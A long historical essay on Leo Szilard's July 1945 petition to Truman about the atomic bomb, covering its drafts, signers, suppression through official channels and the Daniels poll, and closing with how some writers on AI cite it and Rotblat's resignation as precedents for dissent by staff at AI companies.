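# The 1945 Szilard petition as a precedent for dissent by staff at AI companies

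## What did the petition ask for, and who signed it?

In the Szilard petition, scientists who had helped to build the first atomic bombs asked President Harry S. Truman to set conditions on any use of the weapon against Japan. They did not ask for a ban on the bomb or a harmless demonstration of it, though popular accounts often say they did. The physicist Leo Szilard wrote the petition in July 1945, about three weeks before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and 69 colleagues at a secret laboratory in Chicago signed it with him. It never reached Truman. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the petition, or the atomic scientists in general, when they discuss whether staff at companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should object to their employers' plans, resign or warn the public.

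### Szilard and the Manhattan Project

Szilard did as much as anyone to start the work on the atomic bomb that he later tried to restrain. He was a Hungarian who had made his career in Berlin, and he left Germany within days of the Reichstag fire of 1933. In London that September, he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If one neutron could split an atom and release two, and each of those split another atom, the reaction would keep itself going. This story comes from his own recollections, which Gest quotes at length in *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*. German chemists split uranium at the end of 1938, and Szilard saw what Nazi Germany might do with the discovery. He drafted the letter of 2 August 1939 in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build extremely powerful bombs. Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium, whose first grant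 was $6,000, according to Nagamiya (2026) in *The Atomic Bomb*.

The Manhattan Project, the secret Army programme that built the bombs, formally began in August 1942 under General Leslie Groves. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons, and sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, produced the uranium and plutonium. Szilard worked at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory, or Met Lab, where he helped Enrico Fermi build the first nuclear reactor, which first ran on 2 December 1942. His role then shrank because Groves "hated the man" and worked to exclude him (Wellerstein, 2014, *Leo Szilard, war criminal?*).

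Germany surrendered in May 1945 without an atomic bomb, which ended the fear behind the 1939 letter. Szilard had already tried to see Roosevelt, who died on 12 April before they could meet. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he next took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to become Secretary of State, who refused to share it with Truman. The petition followed in July.

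### The text of 17 July

The final version, Szilard's *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), has eight paragraphs. In the first, the signers reminded Truman that he, as Commander-in-Chief, would decide whether to use the bomb, and that the American people did not know about the discoveries behind the weapon. In the second, they explained why they were writing now. Until recently they had feared an atomic attack on the United States, and a counterattack with the same weapon might have been the only defence. With Germany beaten, they wrote, "this danger is averted".

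The petition's main claim is in its third paragraph. The signers conceded that atomic attacks "may very well be an effective method of warfare" and that the war had to end quickly. But they argued that such attacks on Japan "could not be justified, at least not unless" the United States first published in detail the terms it would impose after the war and gave Japan an opportunity to surrender. In the fourth paragraph, they accepted that if those terms assured the Japanese of a peaceful life in their homeland and Japan still refused to surrender, the United States "might then, in certain circumstances, find itself forced" to use the bomb, though never without seriously considering the moral responsibilities.

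In the next three paragraphs, the signers considered what might follow the war. They warned that a nation that set the precedent of using atomic energy for destruction might have to answer for "an era of devastation on an unimaginable scale". If rival powers held such weapons without any control, American cities would be in continuous danger of sudden annihilation. The signers argued that the American lead therefore carried an "obligation of restraint", and that violating it would make it harder for the United States to bring the weapon under control afterwards.

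The petition's last paragraph contains two requests. The signers asked Truman to rule that the United States would not use atomic bombs in this war unless it had published the surrender terms in detail and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. If Japan did refuse, they asked him to decide himself whether to use the bombs, considering their arguments and "all the other moral responsibilities which are involved". Japan's refusal alone would therefore not have authorized an atomic attack.

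Szilard's petition lacks several requests that people remember it making. Kirstein (2001), in *Manhattan Project Scientists and the Use of the Atomic Bomb*, examined the archival copies and found no request for a test demonstration in any of Szilard's petitions. Szilard also didn't ask for an explicit warning that an atomic weapon existed, or for a promise that Japan could keep its emperor, and he never defined "in detail". A Met Lab committee that included Szilard had asked for a demonstration in the Franck Report of June 1945. In 1946 R. Gordon Arneson, who had kept the records of the committee advising the government on the bomb, already misdescribed the petition as urging that the bomb not be used at all in that war. The radio commentator Raymond Swing told his listeners that scientists had pleaded for a test demonstration first, and Jacob Bronowski later wrote much the same of Szilard.

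Kirstein goes further and argues that Szilard did not significantly depart from the Truman administration's policy. That seems too strong. Truman's advisers had recommended using the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. The signers asked for much less than a ban, but they wanted the United States to publish its surrender terms, and Japan to refuse them, before the bomb was used.

### The stronger draft of 3 July

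Two weeks before the final petition of 17 July, Szilard circulated a harsher version, which survives as *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President* (1945). In it he called atomic bombs "primarily a means for the ruthless annihilation of cities" and compared the ongoing American air raids on Japanese cities with the German raids on England, which the American public had condemned only a few years before. Neither passage is in the final text, which has the paragraphs on rival powers and on restraint in place of the attack on the air war. The draft's phrase "the destruction of Japanese cities by means of atomic bombs" became "attacks by atomic bombs".

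The closing request changed as well. In the draft, Szilard ended by asking Truman to forbid any use of atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war", and the condition about surrender terms appeared only five paragraphs earlier. This separation explains a long disagreement over what the draft meant. Arthur Compton, the director of the Met Lab, remembered it as a call to reject the bomb outright, which fits the closing request. Kirstein calls that a misreading, since the body of the draft allowed for a re-examination if Japan refused to surrender. *The First Nuclear Protest* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the closing request and the line about annihilation without the condition, so its readers will naturally take the petition for a demand for a ban.

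Szilard rewrote the petition to broaden its support, removing the criticism of city bombing and the draft's unqualified final sentence. The draft had drawn 59 signatures in Chicago and the final version drew 70, a modest gain of 11, though Szilard later remembered about 53 for the draft. Those who signed the softer version still disagreed a good deal. When Szilard handed the petition to Compton on 19 July, he reported that some signers favoured an early use of the bomb, because delay might look like concealment and make other nations distrustful. Others feared an arms race with Russia if the United States showed the weapon before it had settled its post-war course.

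### What Szilard expected

Szilard sent the 3 July draft to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos with a cover letter (*Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*). He wrote that the petition rested on "purely moral considerations" because arguments from expediency ran both ways and needed a longer analysis than a short petition could hold. He did not expect to succeed, but "however small the chance might be" of influencing events, he thought it mattered that a large number of scientists should go "clearly and unmistakably on record" against using the bombs in that phase of the war.

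Szilard argued for signing by comparing the scientists with ordinary Germans. Many of his colleagues held that these Germans shared the guilt for their country's acts because they had not protested. The scientists did not accept the excuse that a protest would have been useless, even though the Germans would have risked life and liberty by protesting. The scientists themselves risked only the displeasure of some of the people in charge. Szilard thought secrecy added to their duty, because the public did not know that a choice existed, so only those who worked on atomic power could form an opinion and declare it.

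The letter matters in judging whether the petition failed because it shows what Szilard expected a month before Hiroshima. He thought the petition was unlikely to have much influence but more likely to leave a record, though the government kept that record secret until 1958. He said much the same in a 1960 interview, a claim that might look like an excuse if he had made it only then.

### The signers in Chicago

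The 70 people who signed the final petition all worked at the Met Lab or its outposts, and most were not prominent. Going by the job titles in Gene Dannen's annotated copy of the petition, 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their title, and another 14 were associate chemists, physicists, biologists and the like. At least a dozen worked in biology, medicine or health rather than on reactors or materials. Ten were women, including Mildred Ginsberg, whose job title was "computer", meaning a person who did calculations. Two belonged to the Army's technical detachment.

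Senior staff also signed, including Walter Bartky, an assistant director of the laboratory; Austin Brues, who ran the biology division; and Eugene Wigner, who had led the design of the reactors that made plutonium. Of the seven members of the committee behind the Franck Report, only Szilard and the physician J. J. Nickson signed. James Franck was among the five who did not. The usual accounts don't include their reasons, but they may have felt that they had already given their views in the report.

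In its files, the Army later sorted the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and noted when many of them left the project. Dannen infers that officials meant to retaliate. Kirstein found no evidence of a purge but describes continued surveillance. According to the Nuclear Museum, few of the signers kept working on weapons after the war, because many could not get a security clearance and others did not want the work.

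### Oak Ridge, and why the totals disagree

Writers have put the number of signatures anywhere from "several" to 155, in large part because Szilard's supporters in Chicago signed nine separate copies and no master sheet existed. Each copy had between two and fourteen names. Szilard usually gave the total as 67. The best figure for the petition of 17 July is 70, from an archival list that combines the nine copies.

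The larger totals include signatures from Oak Ridge. Wigner took Szilard's petition there, and staff were willing to sign it until the military stopped its circulation on the ground that it hinted at a usable bomb. The Oak Ridge staff also wrote their own petitions. On 13 July, 18 of them backed Szilard's first draft but replaced its last paragraph. They wanted "convincing warnings" that Japan would face a new weapon if it refused to surrender, and for the allies to share the responsibility. Another 67 signed a text recommending that the United States describe and demonstrate the weapon's powers before any unrestricted use.

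Gest was one of the 67, and his memoir shows how the two documents came to be confused. He calls himself a signer of the Szilard petition, but the copy of his signature page that he obtained from the National Archives has the Oak Ridge text, which requests a demonstration.

The three sympathetic petitions had 155 signatures, with 70 in Chicago and 18 and 67 at Oak Ridge. The historians Kai Bird and Lawrence Lifschultz gave that total for Szilard's petition alone. Kirstein counts 157 on all the petitions. The extra two people probably wrote an Oak Ridge counter-petition opposing Szilard. Gest's total of about 152 uses 67 for Chicago instead of 70. Mitchell wrote of "over 150 signatures" in 2021, which is fair for the three sympathetic petitions together but not for Szilard's alone.

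### Those who declined

The petition made no progress at Los Alamos. Szilard had asked Edward Teller, a fellow Hungarian later known as the father of the hydrogen bomb, to gather signatures there, but Teller refused in a letter, *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request* (1945). Teller wrote that he had worked on the bomb because the problems interested him, and that no amount of protest would "save our souls". He did not believe that anyone could outlaw a single weapon. The only hope, he thought, was to get rid of war, which required people to learn the facts, and "for this purpose actual combat use might even be the best thing." He argued that the "accident" of having built the bomb gave scientists no right to a voice in how the country used it. The one cause he felt entitled to take up was ending secrecy about the broad issues.

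Teller added that if Szilard ever convinced him, he would quit rather than start protesting. (The transcription in Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, has "keep working" at this point, but "quit" fits the sentences before it, where Teller says that a sense of duty could keep him out of such work.)

Teller later gave a different account, saying that Oppenheimer had talked him out of circulating the petition on the ground that scientists "have no business to meddle in political pressure of that kind", and that he was ashamed of having given in. Oppenheimer did hold that view, and the petition did not circulate at his laboratory. But Wellerstein found among Oppenheimer's papers a copy of the 1945 letter that Teller had sent to Oppenheimer, with a handwritten note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views. The note suggests that Teller shared Oppenheimer's opinion, and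 it deserves more weight than his recollection decades later. In his memoirs Teller wrote that Szilard had been right that the scientists bore a special responsibility, and that Oppenheimer had been right that they knew too little about politics. He now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent Truman the plan.

The counter-petition came from George Parker and D. S. Ballantine at Oak Ridge. They accused Szilard of exposing the project's security and claimed to speak especially for those with sons and daughters fighting in the Pacific. They argued that new weapons always cause alarm and that this one too would become an "everyday implement of war". In a separate letter to Compton, Parker welcomed the effect the bomb would have on Russia. Parker and Ballantine described Szilard's petition more accurately than many of its later admirers have, noting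 that he allowed for the bomb's use if practical necessity demanded it.

Some people had reasons other than disagreement for not signing. Groves had divided the work so that employees knew only what their own job required, and many did not know they were making a bomb. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, heard of the petition and thought it was a good idea, but she believed the military had made its decision long before.

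### The Daniels poll

Compton also wanted to know what the Met Lab staff as a whole thought, and he had the chemist Farrington Daniels poll them. In his report, *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945), Daniels describes how section chiefs showed five options to members of their groups, who each put the number of their choice in an envelope. About two-thirds of the academic staff in the sections he covered took part, 150 people in all. (Daniels dates the vote to Thursday, 18 July, but that day was a Wednesday.)

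| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way most effective militarily in bringing prompt surrender at least human cost to US forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give "a military demonstration in Japan", then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
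| 4. Make no military use of the weapon, but demonstrate it publicly | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep the weapon as secret as possible and do not use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

People have added up these votes in at least four ways:

- Options 2, 3 and 4 all contain the word "demonstration". Together they have 69 + 39 + 16 = 124 votes, or 83%, which is the source of Mitchell's statement that over 80% favoured a demonstration shot.
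- Options 2 and 3 have 108 votes, or 72%. *U.S. News and World Report* used this figure in 1960 for those who wanted a demonstration and then a new chance to surrender.
- Options 1 and 2 have 92 votes, or 61%. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, wrote in his memoirs that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting.
- Options 3, 4 and 5 have 58 votes, or 39%, so one can also say that about 40% were opposed or hesitant.

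The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the results differ because Mitchell counts the 69 people who chose option 2 as wanting a demonstration, while Nichols counts them as wanting an attack. The wording allows both readings. Kirstein points out that "military demonstration" could mean a limited strike on a military target with few civilian deaths, but that officials also used it as a euphemism for atomic bombing of both military and civilian targets. Daniels's ballot did not define the term, and voters may have understood it differently.

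Two totals are the same whatever those 69 people had in mind. Options 1, 2 and 3, which all allowed eventual full use of the bomb, received 131 votes, or 87%. Option 1 was the only one that put no step before full use, and 127 people, or 85%, chose a different option. Neither total measures support for Szilard's petition, because the ballot had no option about publishing the surrender terms.

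## How was the petition stopped, and would delivery have changed anything?

Szilard turned to a petition only after other attempts had failed. By July 1945 the government had heard the scientists' main objections, asked its own scientific advisers about them and decided to go ahead.

### Byrnes, the Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

Szilard had not always opposed using the bomb. In January 1944 he urged Vannevar Bush, who had directed the uranium research before the Army took over, to speed up the work. He reasoned that unless atomic weapons were used in this war, the public would not grasp their power and would not make the sacrifices peace required, according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US Energy Department history. By March 1945 he was more worried about what would follow the war. In the memorandum for Roosevelt, quoted in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers,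 2002), he warned that an enemy could smuggle a few bombs across the long American coastline, truck them into major cities and detonate them later.

After Roosevelt died, Truman's staff sent Szilard to see James Byrnes at his home in Spartanburg, South Carolina. He went on 28 May with Walter Bartky and the chemist Harold Urey. Szilard did not know that Byrnes represented Truman on the Interim Committee, which War Secretary Henry Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy. *William Lanouette's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2014), with Szilard's biographer, recounts two reasons Byrnes gave for using the bomb. The government had spent $2 billion without telling Congress, and Byrnes expected endless hearings if it had nothing to show for the money. He also thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union "more manageable" in Eastern Europe. Szilard feared that using it would start an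 arms race with the Soviet Union. Four days after the meeting, Byrnes proposed that the United States use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible, and the committee agreed.

The next attempt came from a group at the Met Lab. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the laboratory had largely finished its part of the work, which gave its staff more time for second thoughts than their colleagues had at Los Alamos. Younger scientists held seminars on the bomb's future even though the Army had told them to meet only in twos and threes. In the Franck Report of 11 June 1945, James Franck's committee argued that a surprise attack on Japan would cost the United States support around the world, start an arms race and spoil the chance of an international agreement. The committee wanted to demonstrate the bomb to the world first, on a "desert or a barren island". It did not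 rule out a later attack if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

Arthur Compton forwarded the report to Stimson the next day. In his covering memorandum, he objected that holding back the bomb might make the war "longer and more expensive of human lives". Byers thinks he meant to blunt the report's effect, but *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reports that he also urged Stimson to study it. As a member of the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, with Oppenheimer, Fermi and the physicist Ernest Lawrence, Compton then helped write the official answer to his own staff.

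Teaching American History's *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* reprints the panel's reply of 16 June. The panel members reported that their colleagues disagreed about how to use the bomb. They could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They also disclaimed any special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. That disclaimer is hard to reconcile with their recommendation, which was a military judgement.

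On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed its advice to use the bomb at the earliest opportunity. Five days later Stimson's assistant George Harrison summarized the Franck Report for him. Stimson therefore knew of the scientists' dissent three weeks before Szilard finished his petition.

### Eighteen days in official channels

Szilard accepted Groves's demand that the petition go through official channels. He mailed it to Compton on 19 July, according to a receipt for classified material in Szilard's papers. He enclosed six unsigned copies and sealed the signed one in a separate envelope, which only people authorized to open the President's mail were to open. He hoped this would keep the names from the Army, but the Army later had lists of the signers.

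Compton passed the papers to Colonel Nichols on 24 July, and Nichols sent them to Groves by military police courier the next day. Nichols wrote in his covering letter that "the more informed individuals" in Chicago supported the existing plans. But he still urged Groves to forward the papers to the President "with proper comments", as Knebel and Bailey reported from the project's files in *Secret Revealed After 18 Years* (1963). Groves kept the papers for a week, then sent them on 1 August to Stimson's office, where the staff filed them.

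| Date (1945) | The petition | The war |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Szilard is still collecting signatures | Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, in New Mexico |
| 17 July | Date of the final text | Potsdam Conference opens in Germany |
| 19 July | Szilard sends it to Compton | |
| 24 July | Compton sends it to Nichols | |
| 25 July | Nichols sends it to Groves | The Army orders atomic attacks on Japan |
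| 26 July | Groves has it | Potsdam Declaration |
| 28 July | Groves has it | Japan's prime minister says his government will ignore the Declaration |
| 1 August | Groves sends it to Stimson's office | |
| 6 August | In Stimson's files | Hiroshima |
| 9 August | In Stimson's files | Nagasaki; Soviet troops attack Japanese forces in Manchuria |

Szilard sent the petition 18 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Compton had it for five of those days, Nichols for one, Groves for seven and Stimson's office for five.

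The official reason for going no further, according to notes that Kirstein attributes to R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's secretary, was that sending the papers to the White House would have served "no useful purpose", particularly since Truman was out of the country. The notes do not name the person who decided this. Arneson's own recollections show that Truman's absence is a weak excuse, since officials who could get the public statement on the bomb to him at Potsdam could have sent him a petition that same week. On 30 July the War Department cabled Truman about the statement, and he wrote his approval on the back of the message. Arneson told Johnson (1989), in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview*, that he flew to Potsdam with the statement and handed it over on the morning Truman left.

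The Nuclear Museum says that Secretary of War Stimson was still in Europe when the petition reached his office, but Kirstein says that he had returned. Truman addressed his cabled answer to the Secretary of War in Washington, which supports Kirstein. Whether Stimson ever looked at the petition is unknown.

### What Groves wanted

Groves's hostility to Szilard is well documented. In the autumn of 1942 he asked the Secretary of War's office to intern Szilard as an enemy alien for the rest of the war. The office refused on Compton's advice, and Groves had Szilard watched instead. Lanouette told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Groves ordered his security staff to continue the surveillance even though they had found nothing.

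On 4 July 1945 Groves wrote to Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, who had employed Szilard at Oxford before the war. Groves asked what Cherwell and Szilard had discussed in Washington in May 1943, and said that Szilard had not shown "wholehearted cooperation in the maintenance of security". Cherwell replied on 12 July that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to answer Cherwell's question about a point from their Oxford work because he now worked for the American government.

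Dannen (1995), who reproduces the letters in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, infers that Groves wanted grounds for a charge under the Espionage Act. Groves wrote that he was collecting facts "to prevent any unjustified action", which is compatible with Dannen's reading but doesn't prove it. It is also uncertain whether the petition prompted the letter, since the first draft of the petition was only a day old. The Nuclear Museum dates the inquiry to after the bombing and describes it as a search for a way to punish Szilard, but Groves wrote the letter on July 4, before the bombing.

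There is also evidence that Groves wanted no one to hesitate about using the bomb. In March 1945 the Under Secretary of War asked him whether anyone was "flinching" from it. By his own record, Groves answered that flinching would make a "complete mess" of everything, including the reputations of everyone who had authorized the work. It is reasonable to infer that he held the petition for a week so that it would arrive too late, but nobody has produced a document in which he gives that reason. Stimson, to whom Groves would have sent the papers, was away at Potsdam for part of that week, until at least 25 July. Groves was also preparing for the attack, and on 30 July he sent General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, a report on the bomb's destructive power and the schedule for delivering the weapons.

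Besides his being busy, his defenders can point to the need for secrecy. Admiral William Leahy called the bomb "the best kept secret of the entire war", according to the U.S. Army's history of the decision, and only a handful of officials in Washington knew of it. Every copy of the petition that circulated among the laboratories for signatures revealed that the United States had atomic bombs. His defenders can add that the signers lacked information available to the President's advisers, such as casualty estimates for an invasion. Marshall had told Truman on 18 June to expect 31,000 casualties in the first month. The scientists were also represented by the Scientific Panel, which was Arneson's reason for treating the petition as unnecessary.

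These are good arguments for stopping people from circulating the petition, but much weaker ones for keeping it from Truman, who already knew the secret and headed the chain of command. The signers had followed the rules by using official channels. The panel had reported that scientists disagreed, but it had answered the Franck Report a month before the petition existed and could not speak for the 70 people who signed.

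### Did the Potsdam Declaration meet the condition?

The signers asked that the United States not use atomic bombs unless Japan had first refused detailed, published surrender terms. Nine days after the date on the petition, the United States, Britain and China issued the Potsdam Declaration. They demanded the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces and warned that the alternative was "prompt and utter destruction". Under their terms, the Allies would occupy Japan, confine its sovereignty to the home islands and try its war criminals. Disarmed soldiers could return home to lead peaceful lives, and the occupation would end once the Japanese had freely chosen a peaceful government.

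The Potsdam Declaration did not mention an atomic bomb. This matters for the Oak Ridge scientists who had asked for a warning about a new weapon, but Szilard's signers had not asked for one. On a literal reading, the Declaration and Japan's response come close to meeting the condition in Szilard's petition.

Two objections remain. First, the signers wanted the terms "in detail", but the Allies left out the term that mattered most in Tokyo, the fate of the emperor. An earlier draft had promised that he could stay. Byrnes was inclined to drop the promise, and Stimson tried as late as 24 July to restore it but failed. Second, it is debatable whether Japan had refused. Prime Minister Kantaro Suzuki told reporters that his government could only "ignore" the Declaration, while Foreign Minister Shigenori Togo privately told his ambassador in Moscow that they were studying it carefully.

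The order of events also counts against Truman's government. General Thomas Handy signed the strike order on 25 July, a day before the Allies published any terms. He set the first attack for after about 3 August, so Truman could still have cancelled it if Japan had accepted. But Truman wrote in his diary on 25 July that he was sure Japan would not. The historian Tsuyoshi Hasegawa argues that Truman needed a refusal to justify the bomb. Either way, Truman did not make the kind of ruling the signers had requested.

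Nor could he weigh the signers' arguments, as they had also asked, because he never saw them.

### What Truman would have done with it

No version of the petition could have reached Truman in Washington before the bombing, because he left for Europe on 6 July, three days after the date on Szilard's first draft. The Army already had its orders by the time Groves had the final text. Handy's directive named four possible targets for the first bomb and provided for further attacks as soon as more bombs were ready. The attacks needed no further approval from Truman, so he would have had to intervene to stop them.

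Historians disagree about how open Truman was to not using the bomb. Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin hold that he made "a real decision" among different forms of diplomacy and warfare. Barton Bernstein thinks he never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb, and Robert Norris describes his role as deciding not to override existing plans. Groves said Truman was "like a little boy on a toboggan" and that all he could have done was say no. Knebel and Bailey found no sign in the project's files that he ever made an affirmative decision.

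The petition looks weak on either view. If Bernstein is right, a letter from 70 mostly junior scientists would have had to overturn an assumption that all of Truman's senior advisers shared or accepted. If Alperovitz is right, Truman had rejected alternatives proposed by people he knew and trusted. Acting Secretary of State Joseph Grew, a former ambassador to Tokyo, had told him in June that failing to clarify the emperor's position would prolong the war.

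Other dissent got further than the petition but achieved no more. On 27 June, Ralph Bard, the Under Secretary of the Navy, proposed giving Japan a preliminary warning. Knebel and Bailey believed that Truman saw Bard's memorandum, along with a letter from O. C. Brewster, an engineer on the project, who wrote that the bomb "must not be permitted to exist on earth". Alperovitz cites signs that Bard discussed the matter with Truman, but Bard later denied that they had met, and the White House appointment logs support his denial.

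Whether the bomb was necessary is a separate question. The US Strategic Bombing Survey concluded in 1946 that Japan would in all probability have surrendered before 1 November 1945 without the bomb, a Soviet attack or an invasion. Alperovitz argues that a promise about the emperor and a Soviet declaration of war would together have been enough. Bernstein, Hasegawa and Richard Frank interpret the intercepted Japanese cables as evidence that the government was far from ready to surrender, and Herbert Bix doubts that a promise about the emperor would have changed this. Their view is supported by Togo's response in July to Japan's ambassador in Moscow, who advised him to accept unconditional surrender provided that the imperial house survived. Togo rejected the advice. So even if the petition had persuaded Truman to publish better terms, Japan might well have turned them down, which would have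 fully met the signers' condition.

In their petition, Szilard and his co-signers did not ask Truman to negotiate. In 1960, however, Szilard said that staging a demonstration was not the real issue, because violence would have been unnecessary "if we had been willing to negotiate".

Delivering the petition would almost certainly not have saved Hiroshima. Nagasaki is a little less clear. Bernstein and Sherwin argue that the United States could have avoided the second attack if policymakers had kept control of the bombs instead of delegating it to Groves. The signers had asked for something similar, that the President himself make the decision. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no one drop another atomic bomb without his express authority. If he had received the petition a week earlier, he might have asked who was deciding about the second bomb, though nothing in his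 conduct before Hiroshima suggests that he would have.

### Secret after the war

Szilard said he was relieved after Hiroshima because he could finally talk about the bomb in public. He tried to publish the petition in the journal *Science*. Groves told the editors that it was secret and, according to Lanouette, had it stamped that way. The Manhattan District, the Army's formal name for the project, wrote to Szilard that the end of the fighting did not change the limits on releasing information.

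The petition contained no technical secrets, and the bomb was public knowledge after 6 August. The authorities were also selective about what the public could read. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published the much longer Franck Report in May 1946. Stimson (1947) defended the bombing in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, published in *Harper's Magazine*, and quoted the Scientific Panel's advice that there was no acceptable alternative, but readers had no access to the petition to compare with it.

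Dates for the end of the petition's secrecy vary, probably because officials cleared the papers copy by copy. The Atomic Energy Commission cancelled the classification on Szilard's own copy on 23 July 1957. The archival copy of his cover letter has stamps from 1958 and November 1961. Lanouette dates the petition's release to 1961 and its publication to 1963, a year before Szilard died. Its existence had leaked by May 1946, when an Army general told the pacifist A. J. Muste that "some sixty scientists" had signed it. People thus discussed the petition for more than a decade without being able to read it, which helps to explain why so many of them misremembered it as a plea for a demonstration or a ban.

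### The fight over civilian control

Many of the same scientists did far better when they campaigned in public. In the autumn of 1945, staff at Chicago, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos formed associations that grew into the Federation of American Scientists, and the Chicago group founded the *Bulletin*. They first opposed the May-Johnson Bill, which they believed would leave atomic energy under the Army's control. They argued that other countries would not trust an American offer of international control if soldiers ran the American programme.

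Szilard recruited witnesses against the bill, including Urey. Lanouette also names Oppenheimer and Fermi among them, though both had at first supported the bill. John Simpson, a young physicist who had signed the petition, testified before the Senate's special committee on atomic energy. The bill failed. Szilard then worked with White House lawyers on the alternative sponsored by Senator Brien McMahon, which became the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and put a civilian commission in charge.

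The main difference from July 1945 was that Groves no longer controlled the scientists' route to the decision-makers. Congress had to pass a law, and scientists could testify at its hearings. They had months to organize, compared with 18 days for the petition. The public now knew what the scientists had built and wanted to hear from them, and the scientists had a specific bill to defeat and another to support.

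The scientists also agreed more widely on what they were asking for. D. S. Ballantine, who in July had accused Szilard of endangering the project's security, signed an Oak Ridge petition in September that criticized Groves for claiming the American monopoly would last. Opposing the May-Johnson Bill did not risk prolonging a war, which had been the strongest reason for declining to sign in July.

Groves had expected to run the atomic programme in peacetime, but he lost the chance. He had already told Nichols not to renew Szilard's contract. The scientists had wanted a civilian commission for the sake of international control. They did not get international control, and Lanouette thinks they wasted about a year on the domestic fight.

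## How is the petition used in arguments about AI?

Few people who write about AI cite the petition. Most refer instead to the Manhattan Project as a whole, to the 1939 letter to Roosevelt, or to Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who resigned from Los Alamos in 1944. Three essays, by a Cambridge researcher, a former OpenAI employee and a doctoral student in history, do cite the petition but draw different lessons from it. In public statements, AI company employees have mostly cited other episodes from the bomb's history.

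### Objecting too late

Haydn Belfield (2022), in *Are you really in a race?*, makes the fullest case that the scientists used their influence at the wrong time. He wrote for machine learning researchers who might not know the history, and relied on books by Richard Rhodes and by Daniel Ellsberg, a nuclear war planner turned whistleblower. By Belfield's account, the race with Germany was over before the Manhattan Project formally began, because Germany decided against a full programme in June 1942, partly because its physicists expected to need three or four years. Belfield thinks the scientists may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade. He tells a similar story about Ellsberg, who worked in the late 1950s on countering a supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. American intelligence had predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds, but a new estimate in 1961 put the number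 at four.

Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will make the same mistake. They might back a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things a human can, because they believe a rival country is about to build it first. He estimated that such a programme would cost about $84 billion a year if it took 0.4% of national income, the Manhattan Project's peak share. He advises researchers to check whether a race exists and to be wary of demands for secrecy, and he tells them "don't give up your power as an expert too easily".

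He names the petition and summarizes it correctly, including the request that Truman decide personally. But he wrongly blames James Byrnes for keeping it from Truman. This makes one politician seem responsible, when the scientists' own superiors had the petition for most of the time before Hiroshima.

One commenter on the essay objected that the scientists had never given up their power but had used it very effectively for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that scientists have two chances to use their power. They can refuse to campaign for a project before it starts, and they can leave later if the race proves imaginary and they have no influence over the work. He thought the atomic scientists had yielded too easily several times in 1945, over the use of the bomb and over what the government told the public. He added that Oppenheimer, Fermi and others opposed the hydrogen bomb in 1949, lost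 the argument and went on working on it.

Another commenter suspected hindsight bias, arguing that nobody in 1939 could rule out a German bomb and that the worst outcome was so bad that building one first was reasonable. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to start, given what they knew, but found it striking that better information in 1944 did not stop them. A further objection was that he had told two stories of people who overestimated a rival but mentioned only briefly that Americans had underestimated the Soviet Union, expecting it to need a decade to build its first bomb. Belfield accepted that his examples could not establish a general pattern and said he had meant them as a cautionary tale.

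These criticisms weaken his argument about races more than his argument about timing. By July 1945 the Met Lab had largely finished its part of the work, so the Army would still have had its bombs even if all 70 signers had resigned on the day they signed.

### Rotblat's resignation

In the autumn of 1944, while there was still work to do on the bomb, a British associate told Rotblat that Germany had no bomb programme to deter, and he promptly resigned. Ellsberg, whom Belfield quotes, calls him the only Manhattan Project scientist to do so. Under threat of deportation, Rotblat kept his reasons secret so that others would not follow him.

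One of Belfield's commenters pointed out that the other scientists at Los Alamos had access to the same information. The commenter suggested that people who have invested heavily in a project find it hard to abandon, even when their reason for starting has gone. Rotblat later described the work in similar terms: "It becomes an addiction". Scientific American's *This Year’s Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI* (2024), by the mathematician Y Cooper, quotes him but does not mention the petition. Cooper offers AI researchers two models: Rotblat, who later won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Lise Meitner, who refused to join the Manhattan Project. Cooper's modern counterpart to Rotblat is Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI because it trained its models on copyrighted work without paying for it. This parallel is looser, since Newton-Rex objected to how the company obtained its data rather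 than to a danger to the world.

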